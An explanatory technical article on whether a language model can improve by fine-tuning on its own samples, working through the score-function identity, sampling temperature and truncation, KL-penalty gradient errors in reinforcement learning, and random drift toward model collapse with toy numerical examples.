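# Can a language model improve by training on its own samples, with no new signal from outside?

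## How a model samples text, how it is trained on text, and what counts as an outside signal

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on text that people wrote, then use it to write new text, which they can feed back in as training data. The names self-improvement, self-training and self-distillation cover many versions of this loop. Some versions also use an answer key or a program that checks answers. The version that is hardest to judge uses only the model and its own text.

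That version came up in the comments under *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff Scenario* (2026), which the podcast host Liron Shapira posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 March 2026. One commenter suggested that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the developer could train the next model on the record. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of future AI at the Astera Institute, doubted this. He wrote that fine-tuning a model on its own output (that is, training it further on those tokens) doesn't make it smarter and only causes "mode collapse". He thought it might work a little to have the model think for a while and write up a conclusion, then train it on the conclusion without the thinking. But he expected the model to lock in its own mistakes that way and get worse in the long run.

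A commenter disputed the first claim, arguing that with very many samples and ideal gradient descent, fine-tuning does not change the model, because the model is already the best possible predictor of its own samples. Byrnes came to agree, provided the samples are drawn at temperature 1, where temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. He now thought that repeating the process many times below 1 would drive the model towards complete confidence in its most likely next token, and above 1 towards a uniform distribution, though he was not totally sure. The commenter called this a solid guess for the many-sample case.

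They still disagreed about the term "mode collapse". The commenter was uneasy about using it for the low-temperature outcome, because raising the temperature of the new model should bring the old distribution back. On that view, the term fits better when whole regions of the distribution disappear, for example when a model can only write in Vietnamese or starts every answer in the same way. *Mode Collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, uses the term for the loss of variety that many models show after training on human preferences or instructions, and reports that the temperature setting becomes useless in such models. So if raising the temperature undoes the change, the change is milder than mode collapse, and "sharpening" is a better name for it.

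Nobody in the exchange argued that plain fine-tuning on a model's own tokens would improve it. The participants considered that the model might stay the same if the tokens were sampled at temperature 1, become more confident below 1, and become less confident above 1.

### From probabilities to text

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. A vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. The probability of a text $y$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

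$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3). At each position the network computes one real number $z_v$, a logit, for every token $v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

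Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Ancestral sampling is the simplest way to generate text from a language model. The program draws a token from the model's next-token probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of generating a given text is then exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Most other sampling rules generate texts with different probabilities.

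Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, describe the common alternatives as "adapters": functions that take the model's next-token distribution and return a different one, from which the program then draws. Temperature sampling raises each probability to a power and rescales so that the total is 1 again:

$$p^{(T)}_v \propto p_v^{1/T}.$$

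At $T=1$ this is ancestral sampling. As $T$ approaches 0 the program always picks the most probable token. Truncation instead restricts the draw to a set $S$ of tokens:

$$p^{(S)}_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u \in S} p_u} \ \text{ for } v \in S, \qquad p^{(S)}_v = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, $S$ is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so its size changes with the distribution. This is useful because, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a fixed $k$ lets gibberish through when the distribution is sharp and cuts off good options when it is flat.

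*The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates these rules with four tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The rules turn them into quite different distributions:

| Sampling rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral ($T=1$) | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
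| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Such differences compound over a whole text. Dubois and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answer 2,000 prompts under 37 sampling settings. They measured vocabulary variety as the average number of words in a text before the share of distinct words drops below 0.72. Human texts on the same prompts scored about 95. Ancestral samples scored 121, samples at temperature 0.5 scored 28, and samples at temperature 1.3 scored more than 15,000 because the text was nonsense. Describing a training set as "the model's own samples" is therefore incomplete without the sampling rule.

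### Log loss, its gradient and a small example

To train a model, developers adjust $\theta$ so that the texts in a training set become as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the log loss, the average negative log-probability of the $N$ training texts:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big).$$

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random batch, and its direction varies around the one the full set would give. On a single text $y$, the step points along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which statisticians call the score. This vector gives the direction in parameter space that increases the text's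 probability fastest.

As a toy example, suppose a model answers one prompt with a single token, A, B or C. Its only parameters are the logits for these three answers, 0.916, 0.405 and 0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer is A in one version of the example and B in the other, but the model is the same in both.

For a softmax the score has a simple form. Its component for answer $j$ is

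$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[y=j] - p_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=j]$ equals 1 if $j$ is the sampled answer and 0 if not. Suppose the program samples A. The score is then (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and one step with learning rate 0.1 moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.519, 0.287, 0.194). So a single step on a single sample certainly does change the model. The claim of "no change" in the LessWrong thread is about the average over very many samples.

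Two further quantities describe where such changes lead. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

It is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With natural logarithms it is 1.03 for the three-answer model, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

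$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0 only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. If texts come from $p$ and a model assigns them probabilities $q$, the expected log loss is $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$. The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when $q=p$.

Aboulalaâ complains that many accounts use one letter for the unknown distribution that produced the text, the finite sample of it in the training set, and the model's approximation of it. In ordinary training, the source is human writing, and the model's distribution initially differs from it. When the model generates the text by ancestral sampling, the source and the model are the same distribution, so the divergence between them is 0 from the start. The reply to Byrnes relied on this. The finite training set can still differ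 from the distribution they share.

### What counts as an improvement

Here, a model improves if it does better on a measure defined without reference to its own probabilities. One such measure is accuracy, the share of problems on which a sampled answer is correct. Another is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $c$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-c)^k$. The three-answer model therefore has a pass@4 of 0.94 if A is correct and 0.76 if B is. For text in general, where there may be no correct answer, the usual measure is log loss on human writing that the model did not see in training.

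A rise in the model's own confidence does not belong on this list, because high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct". Suppose some procedure moves all the probability onto A. In both versions of the example, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0, and the average probability that the model gives to its own samples rises from 0.38 to 1. But accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1 if A is correct, and falls from 0.3 to 0 if B is correct. The training objective does not distinguish these cases, since nothing in it refers to the world.

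Extra confidence can still raise accuracy. Suppose the model has this 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 profile on every problem in a large set, and that these probabilities are calibrated, so its first choice is correct on 50% of the problems, its second on 30% and its third on 20%. A sampled answer is then correct 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), while a model that always gives its first choice is correct 50% of the time. This gain requires no information about any particular problem. However, the same change worsens the other measures. Pass@4 falls from 0.81 to 0.50, because four identical answers are no better than one. The log loss on the correct answers rises from 1.03 to infinity, because the new model gives probability 0 to the correct answer on half of the problems. Anyone who claims that a model improved on its own samples therefore has to say which measure improved, and ideally would report the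 others too.

### What can enter from outside

A method with "self" in its name may still use an outside signal. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an iterative process that runs without continuous human supervision. This allows teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators, so long as the loop runs by itself once started. That definition is sensible if the goal is to save human labour, but the question here is whether a model can improve without an outside signal. An outside signal is anything that reaches the training loop from beyond the model and bears on which outputs are good, whether or not a person is present when it arrives.

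Reference answers are the obvious case, and a strict reading of "no new signal" excludes them. The two versions of the toy example show what they contribute. The model's logits, samples and probabilities are identical in both versions, so a procedure that uses nothing else must make the same update in both, on average. If that update only shifts probability between A and B, it helps in one version exactly as much as it hurts in the other. Telling the versions apart takes a fact that those three numbers don't contain. (A real model may hold related knowledge elsewhere in its parameters, which more thinking could bring to bear. Byrnes's variant, with its written-up conclusions, is a bet on that, and the strict reading allows it.)

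A method called self-distillation can also use reference answers. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model is trained to match a second copy of itself, with no larger teacher involved. The teacher copy sees reference solutions from the dataset, but the learning copy does not. These solutions are an outside signal, even though both copies are the same model.

Running a program also counts as an outside signal. If the model writes code and an interpreter runs it against tests, the results depend on how the code behaves, which the model may have been wrong about. Yang and colleagues classify code execution as "environment interaction", separate from "synthetic generation", in which the model produces data from its own parameters alone. Only synthetic generation can satisfy the strict reading, and only if nothing from outside then filters or scores the data.

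A prompt that only asks a question comes from outside the model, but it is allowed under the strict reading because it doesn't indicate which answer is right. Requiring the model to write its own questions too would be a different and harder test. Some prompt sets contain more information than the questions themselves. A prompt may include a hint, or a developer may have kept only the problems that the model solves about half the time, which requires an answer key.

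The human choice of settings, such as the temperature, the learning rate and the number of training steps, can be an outside signal that is easier to miss. If people fix these settings in advance, or by a rule that never looks at correct answers, their choice adds no signal about which outputs are good. But if they try twenty combinations and keep the one with the best accuracy on a labelled test, the labels have influenced the final model, even though no training run used them.

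The same goes for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Suppose B is correct, and sixteen runs of the toy model each take a few steps on their own samples. Chance pushes some towards A, some towards B and some towards C. A developer who tests all sixteen and keeps the most accurate one will probably get a model that gives B more than 0.3. The gain is real, and each run on its own meets the strict reading, but the developer used outside information about B, from the test, to choose the model. Testing every checkpoint and publishing the scores would still meet the strict reading, as long as nobody used the scores to decide which model to keep, when to stop or what to try next.

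## Why the average update from a model's own unaltered samples is zero

The commenter who corrected Byrnes relied on the score-function identity, which takes five lines to prove. When texts are drawn from a model by ancestral sampling, their average score, over everything the model could write, is exactly zero. A training step on a text moves the parameters along its score, so the steps from different samples cancel on average, regardless of what the model knows or which answers are correct.

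### The proof for whole texts

Fix a prompt, and write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model gives to a text $y$ after that prompt. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]
&= \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\\
&= \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\\
&= \sum_y \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)\\
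&= \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\\
&= \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the average, with each text weighted by its probability. The second uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the two factors of $p_\theta(y)$ then cancel. The fourth line swaps the sum and the gradient, which is valid when the number of texts is finite, as it is under any limit on length. The probabilities add up to 1 for every setting of the parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

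In practice, the cancellation is the step that can fail. One factor of $p_\theta(y)$ comes from the sampling program and the other from the log loss. They are equal only if the program samples from the distribution that training adjusts.

For the three-answer model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the calculation looks like this:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
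|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |
| B | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) |
| C | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16) |
| Sum | 1 | | (0, 0, 0) |

A gains no advantage on average, even though it appears most often in the training data, because a rarer answer's logit rises more each time that answer appears. C appears in only one sample out of five on average. That sample raises C's logit by 0.8, and each of the other four lowers it by 0.2, so the average change is zero.

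The identity also holds for each prompt separately. So if a developer uses an answer key to choose the prompts and then trains on the model's unaltered replies, the key has no effect on the average update.

The average change in the parameters is exactly zero. Accuracy, pass@k and the probabilities are nonlinear functions of the parameters, so their average change is zero only to first order in the learning rate. In the example, one step with learning rate 0.1 leaves the probability of A at 0.49985 on average, instead of 0.5. This difference comes from the randomness of the individual steps and occurs whether A or B is correct.

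*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for a single token. The researchers, at Apple, improved models by training them on their own unverified code, sampled with a changed temperature and truncation. They use the proof to explain why these changes matter, writing that self-training without them is a fixed point and produces no signal.

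### The same result at every token

A text's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its score is a sum of next-token scores:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

After any particular prefix, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1. The five-line proof therefore works again with tokens in place of texts:

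$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t \mid x, y_{<t}\big] = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0.$$

This statement is stronger than the first because it rules out scores that lean one way early in a text and make up for it later. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale difference sequence if each term averages zero given everything before it. The standard example is the winnings from successive rounds of a fair game. Pang, Luo and Jin (2025) use this property in *TIC-GRPO* to show that the cross terms average zero when a text's score is squared, so the average squared length of the score is the sum of the average squared lengths of its parts.

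The token-level version implies that the average update is still zero if a developer cuts every text off at 32 tokens, or computes the loss only on tokens that follow a line break. In general, a rule for stopping or skipping keeps the average at zero if it depends only on the prefix. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory of such stopping rules for robots, with actions in place of tokens. It also shows that the guarantee can fail if the rule depends on what happened later. The guarantee can also fail if the rule depends on the sampled token itself. For example, skipping every token to which the model gave a low probability removes the rare large updates that would have balanced the frequent small ones.

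### The model is already the best predictor of its own samples

The commenter on LessWrong made the same point in terms of prediction. Let $p_0$ be a frozen copy of the model that writes an unlimited supply of text, and let $p_\theta$ be the copy trained on that text. The expected log loss is then $H(p_0) + D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$. The divergence starts at 0, its minimum, so the loss is already as low as it can be before the first step. The model has enough capacity to reach this minimum because it can always represent its own distribution, whereas a small model imitating a large one might not. A larger sample from the frozen copy only gives a more precise estimate of a gradient whose true value is zero.

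This view also shows what happens once the model has moved, which the first proof leaves out. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the logits is $p_\theta - p_0$. Suppose a single step on a sampled A has taken the toy model to (0.519, 0.287, 0.194). Fresh samples from the frozen copy then push the logits back towards the start, on average by (−0.019, 0.013, 0.006) times the learning rate. But if the next samples come from the updated model, the average push is zero at the new position too, so the model has no tendency to return.

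The argument also assumes an unlimited supply of new samples. Ten samples might come out as six As, two Bs and two Cs. If a developer trains the model on those ten over and over, its probabilities will approach (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the values that best predict them.

### Log loss on the samples is not the model's entropy

A model's expected log loss on its own samples has the same value as its entropy, which is 1.03 for the three-answer model, but the two are different quantities. Training lowers the log loss, but it doesn't follow that training on the model's own samples must lower its entropy and make it more confident.

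The mistake is in what the gradient holds still. Fine-tuning treats the samples as fixed data and asks how the loss on those texts would change if the parameters changed. Entropy depends on the parameters twice, because a change in them alters both the log-probabilities and how often each text comes up. *Tuning Random Generators* (2025), a paper on software testing, sets out the derivation line by line. With the sign reversed to give the entropy, the product rule yields

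$$\nabla_\theta H(p_\theta) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_y \log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y).$$

The first sum is the gradient that fine-tuning uses, and the score-function identity makes it zero. Only the second remains:

$$\nabla_\theta H(p_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

So the entropy gradient is an average of scores with unequal weights, where each text's weight is its surprisal, $-\log p_\theta(y)$. For a softmax, *STARE* (2026) gives a simpler form of this gradient, in which the component for answer $v$ is $p_v(-\log p_v - H)$. In the example, the gradient is (−0.168, 0.052, 0.116), so a program that descended it would raise A and lower B and C. Plain fine-tuning on the same samples has an average gradient of (0, 0, 0).

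*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that subtracting any constant from the log-probabilities in the entropy formula doesn't change the result. This follows from the identity, because a constant times the score averages to zero. Baselines in reinforcement learning work for the same reason. For texts of many tokens, the derivation of the entropy gradient in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) needs the token-level version of the identity.

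The training loss on self-generated text estimates the model's entropy, but the training step does not, on average, lower that entropy. If the loss falls steadily, something else is causing the drop. A model can be trained to lower its entropy, but that requires a different gradient.

### A penalty that does not restrain the model

Programmers have made this same mistake in reinforcement learning code. In reinforcement learning a program gives each sampled text a reward, and training makes high-reward texts more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. The usual penalty is the KL divergence $D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$ times a strength $\beta$. Computing it exactly would take a sum over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples with the log-ratio

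$$k(y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Adding $\beta k(y)$ to the loss and letting the software differentiate it does not give the gradient of the KL divergence, even though $k(y)$ averages to the KL divergence over the model's own samples. The software treats the sampled text as fixed, so $p_{\text{ref}}$, which does not depend on $\theta$, drops out of the derivative. That leaves only the score, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, which averages zero over those samples.

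Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, drew attention to this error. For the three-answer model and a reference with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.275 and its true gradient with respect to the logits is (0.321, −0.082, −0.238), so descending it would lower A and raise C, as intended. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio instead gives an average of (0, 0, 0), whatever the reference. The faulty penalty trains the model to make its own samples less probable, while self-training makes them more probable, but both updates average to zero.

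Tang and Munos first tested this on a softmax over 100 options, with four samples per step. With the faulty gradient, the divergence from the reference grew over time, which they attributed to random drift in the parameters. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The version with the faulty penalty moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, regardless of $\beta$.

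Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran a larger comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the penalty is zero on average, its strength shouldn't matter, and training should look as it does with no penalty. The stable runs roughly matched this, but many runs were unstable, including those on Llama at three of the four strengths they tried. They suggest that the term adds noise to every step even though it averages zero. These runs are also evidence that self-training can do harm even when its average update is zero, because they add the same zero-mean term to the update with the sign reversed.

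The remedy is to put back the part of the gradient that the software leaves out. The correct gradient weights each score by the log-ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

A program can get this by subtracting $\beta k(y)$ from the reward and treating it as a constant when differentiating. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating $\tfrac12 k(y)^2$ also works, although that quantity is a biased estimate of the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the weighted score for the same reason. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that reports one estimate's value and uses another's gradient.

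GRPO, a popular method that scores several answers to one prompt against each other, commonly uses a third estimate, $k(y) + e^{-k(y)} - 1$. The extra terms average zero and reduce the noise in the estimate. When the software differentiates the whole expression, the gradient of $k(y)$ again averages zero, and the exponential part yields the gradient of $D(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the divergence with its arguments swapped. So only a term added to reduce noise pulls the model towards the reference, an effect that Tang and Munos call incidental. Shah and colleagues found this version stable but less effective than putting the log-ratio in the reward. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, making that switch improved scores by about 6% in relative terms on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

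### The exact conditions

The identity assumes a particular procedure, and common training recipes depart from it in several ways:

| Condition | What breaks it | Where the average update then points |
|---|---|---|
| The current parameters wrote the samples | Old samples, or several passes over the same ones | Towards the older model, or towards the particular texts in the sample |
| Temperature 1 | Any other temperature | Towards more confidence below 1, less above 1 |
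| No truncation | Top-k or top-p sampling | Towards the tokens that the rule allows |
| Equal weights | Rewards from outside, from the model's confidence or from the model as judge | Towards texts with higher weight |
| No filtering | Keeping only the texts that pass some test | Towards texts that pass |
| The same context in sampling and training | Hints or written reasoning that the program removes before training | Towards what the model writes with the extra help |
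| A plain gradient step | Clipping, or an optimiser that rescales the gradient | Depends on the algorithm |

If the program draws tokens from a distribution $q$ while the model's own distribution is $p$, the average score with respect to the logits is $q - p$. Temperature, truncation and extra context can each make $q$ differ from $p$, which makes this average nonzero.

Filtering can also make the average update nonzero, even if the filter doesn't check for correctness. Suppose the program discards every C from the toy model's samples. The remaining samples are A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, so the average score is (0.125, 0.075, −0.2), and training makes C less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every text has a reward of +1. A filter changes some of those rewards to 0, so one can also see filtering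 as a kind of weighting.

The original GRPO weights texts unequally because it divides each text's contribution by its length. If a developer did this in self-training, a 10-token answer would get ten times the weight of a 100-token answer, and the average update would favour short texts. The token-level identity doesn't prevent this, because a text's final length depends on later tokens.

The last condition is that the optimiser's step is proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent, so that a zero average gradient means a zero average step. Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The first step therefore depends on little more than the gradient's sign. If that step uses one sample, the logit of answer $j$ in the toy model moves up one unit with probability $p_j$ and down one unit otherwise,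 an average of $2p_j - 1$. For the three answers that is (0, −0.4, −0.6), so A's logit rises on average relative to the others although the average gradient is zero. Larger batches should weaken this effect, since their gradients are spread more evenly around zero.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested how well the result holds in a real model. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. In the version closest to the ideal, they sampled at temperature 1 without truncation and used each answer once. The entropy per token on the model's own answers went from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 in the last. In their standard version, which used top-p sampling at 0.95 and two passes over each answer, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117.

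Even the near-ideal version met only some of the conditions. The optimiser was a form of Adam, and in each round the model took nearly 200 steps on answers it had written before the first step. It was also a single run. Accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions rose from 57.3% to 58.2%, a difference of about five questions that could easily be chance. The flat entropy fits the prediction of no systematic sharpening, but training did change the model. After a correction that had roughly matched its average confidence to its accuracy at the start, it finished about 7 percentage points underconfident on the same questions.

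## What a finite number of samples does: random drift and loss of variety

The zero average covers every text a model could write, but a training run uses only a sample of them, and the scores in a sample almost never cancel exactly. The remainder moves the model slightly in a random direction, which is called drift. Drift favours no particular answer, but over many steps it reduces the variety of what the model writes.

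### How far one step moves the model

The size of the random movement depends on how much the score varies from sample to sample. The Fisher information matrix measures this. It is the covariance of the score, and since the score averages zero, there is no mean to subtract:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[s(y)\,s(y)^\top\big], \qquad s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ on $N$ independent samples changes the parameters by

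$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(y^{(i)}\big).$$

The average of $\Delta$ is zero and its covariance is $\eta^2 F/N$. For a small change, the KL divergence between the old and new models is about $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$. (There is no first-order term, again because the score averages zero.) The expected divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta})\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\big) = \frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F^2)}{2N}.$$

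For the three-answer model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.15 & -0.10\\ -0.15 & 0.21 & -0.06\\ -0.10 & -0.06 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\mathrm{tr}(F^2)$, the sum of its squared entries, is 0.204. A step with learning rate 0.1 on one sample gives an expected divergence of about 0.001, and on ten samples about 0.0001.

If every step uses new samples from the current model, the steps are uncorrelated and their variances add, so the expected divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With a steady push in one direction, the distance grows with the number of steps and the divergence with the square of that number. Even a weak push therefore overtakes random drift in a long run. In the earlier example of a filter that discards every C, this happens after about 13 single-sample steps. It happens sooner with larger batches,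 because they reduce the noise without changing the push.

Random drift tends to raise a model's log loss on human text, even though the parameters move in no preferred direction. If a model already predicted human text perfectly, any change in its predictions would raise this loss by exactly the KL divergence above. A real model is not perfect, but long training on human text leaves it near a point where most small random changes to its parameters raise the loss.

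### Refitting to ten samples, over and over

The effect is easier to see when each round of training fully minimises the log loss on its samples, which means setting the model's probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. Suppose we draw ten answers from the three-answer model, set its probabilities this way, draw ten more from the new model, and repeat.

On average, each probability stays the same, because the expected share of As among ten draws is 0.5. But in a single round that share has a standard deviation of 0.16. The next round starts from the shifted probabilities, and nothing moves them back toward 0.5.

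If none of the ten answers is a C, the refitted model gives C a probability of zero and can never produce it again. The chance of this in the first round is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. For B the chance is 0.03, and for A it is 0.001.

We can measure variety by the chance that two sampled answers differ, $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, which starts at 0.62. After one round, sampling two answers means picking two of the ten with replacement. With probability 1/10 both picks land on the same draw, so they match. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability 0.62. Expected variety therefore falls to 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.558, and it shrinks by the same factor in every later round. It is 0.22 after ten rounds and 0.08 after twenty.

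Eventually only one answer remains. The probability of A ends at either 0 or 1 in each run, but its average across runs stays at 0.5, so A wins in half of all runs. B wins in 30% and C in 20%. If A is the correct answer, expected accuracy also stays at 0.5, although every individual run ends at 0 or 1. A developer who did this once could truthfully report that accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, even though the rise was due to chance.

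In the large set of problems from the first section, the model is calibrated and has the same profile on every problem. Drift leaves its sampled accuracy at 38% on average, but pass@4 falls from 0.81 to 0.38 because the model ends up giving the same answer on every try. Sharpening the model until it always gave its first choice would also remove this variety, but it would raise accuracy to 50%.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved these results for a simple language model that keeps a separate set of probabilities for each context. They also bounded the expected number of rounds until one answer remains. For the example here, their bounds come to about 9 and 57, and their simulations suggest that the upper one is much too high. (A standard approximation gives about 15.)

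### The same model in population genetics

Biologists have studied this process for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, random copies of a population's members replace it each generation, and its size stays fixed. Variants of a gene become more or less common by chance alone, which biologists call genetic drift, and eventually one variant takes over. Ten sampled answers correspond to a population of ten, and A, B and C to three variants of a gene. The lecture notes *Population genetics* (2024) explain that every copy present at the start has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. With five As, three Bs and two Cs, the chances of taking over are therefore the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 above.

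Several researchers have noticed the correspondence. *Structural Drift* (2010) applied the theory to chains of learners before deep learning became widespread. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) describes a version in which each round replaces only a fraction $\alpha$ of the text with $M$ newly sampled tokens. A word with frequency $p$ keeps that frequency on average, with a variance of $\alpha^2 p(1-p)/M$. It is missing from the new tokens with probability $(1-p)^M$, so rare words disappear first even though nothing selects against them.

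How fast a symbol disappears depends on how often it appears in the original data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that a symbol which appears $\lambda$ times survives $k$ rounds of refitting with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that appears 100 times is therefore almost certain to survive 10 rounds and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100. Most long contexts, however, appear only once, and a model that stored each context separately would lose all variety in what follows them in a single round. Neural networks share parameters between contexts, which presumably protects them from the worst of this loss.

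Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compared small trained networks with the exact predictions of the Wright–Fisher model. Two networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost it faster, because it concentrated on its most common outputs. Adding one adjustable bias to the model's copying step reproduced both departures. The Wright–Fisher model is therefore a reasonable baseline for the effect of sampling alone, but it doesn't predict how fast a particular network will lose variety.

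### Several passes over the same batch

After the first step on a batch, its samples come from an older version of the model, so further steps on that batch are no longer guaranteed to average zero. If six of the ten answers are A, the first step raises the probability of A, and a second step on the same answers raises it again. These steps point in nearly the same direction, so they add up, whereas steps on fresh samples would partly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected divergence after ten steps is about 10 times that of a single step if each step uses a new batch, and about 70 times if they all use the same one. Training on one batch until the model fits it completely raises the expected divergence to about 0.1, a thousand times the single-step value.

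Repeated passes over the same data do not always do serious harm. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few passes over a whole corpus did little harm, and other work in which a small, heavily repeated part of the data did harm out of proportion to its size. The size of the sample also matters, because a billion tokens will typically deviate far less by chance from the distribution they were drawn from than ten answers will.

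Liu and Han found that chance effects can also build up across a batch when its prompts share random draws. They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Like most such programs, it uses a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. When a developer sets one seed for a batch, vLLM gives every prompt the same draws. A token favored by the draw at the tenth position is therefore favored there in thousands of unrelated texts. Each text is still a correct sample on its own, so nobody could detect the problem by looking at one prompt.

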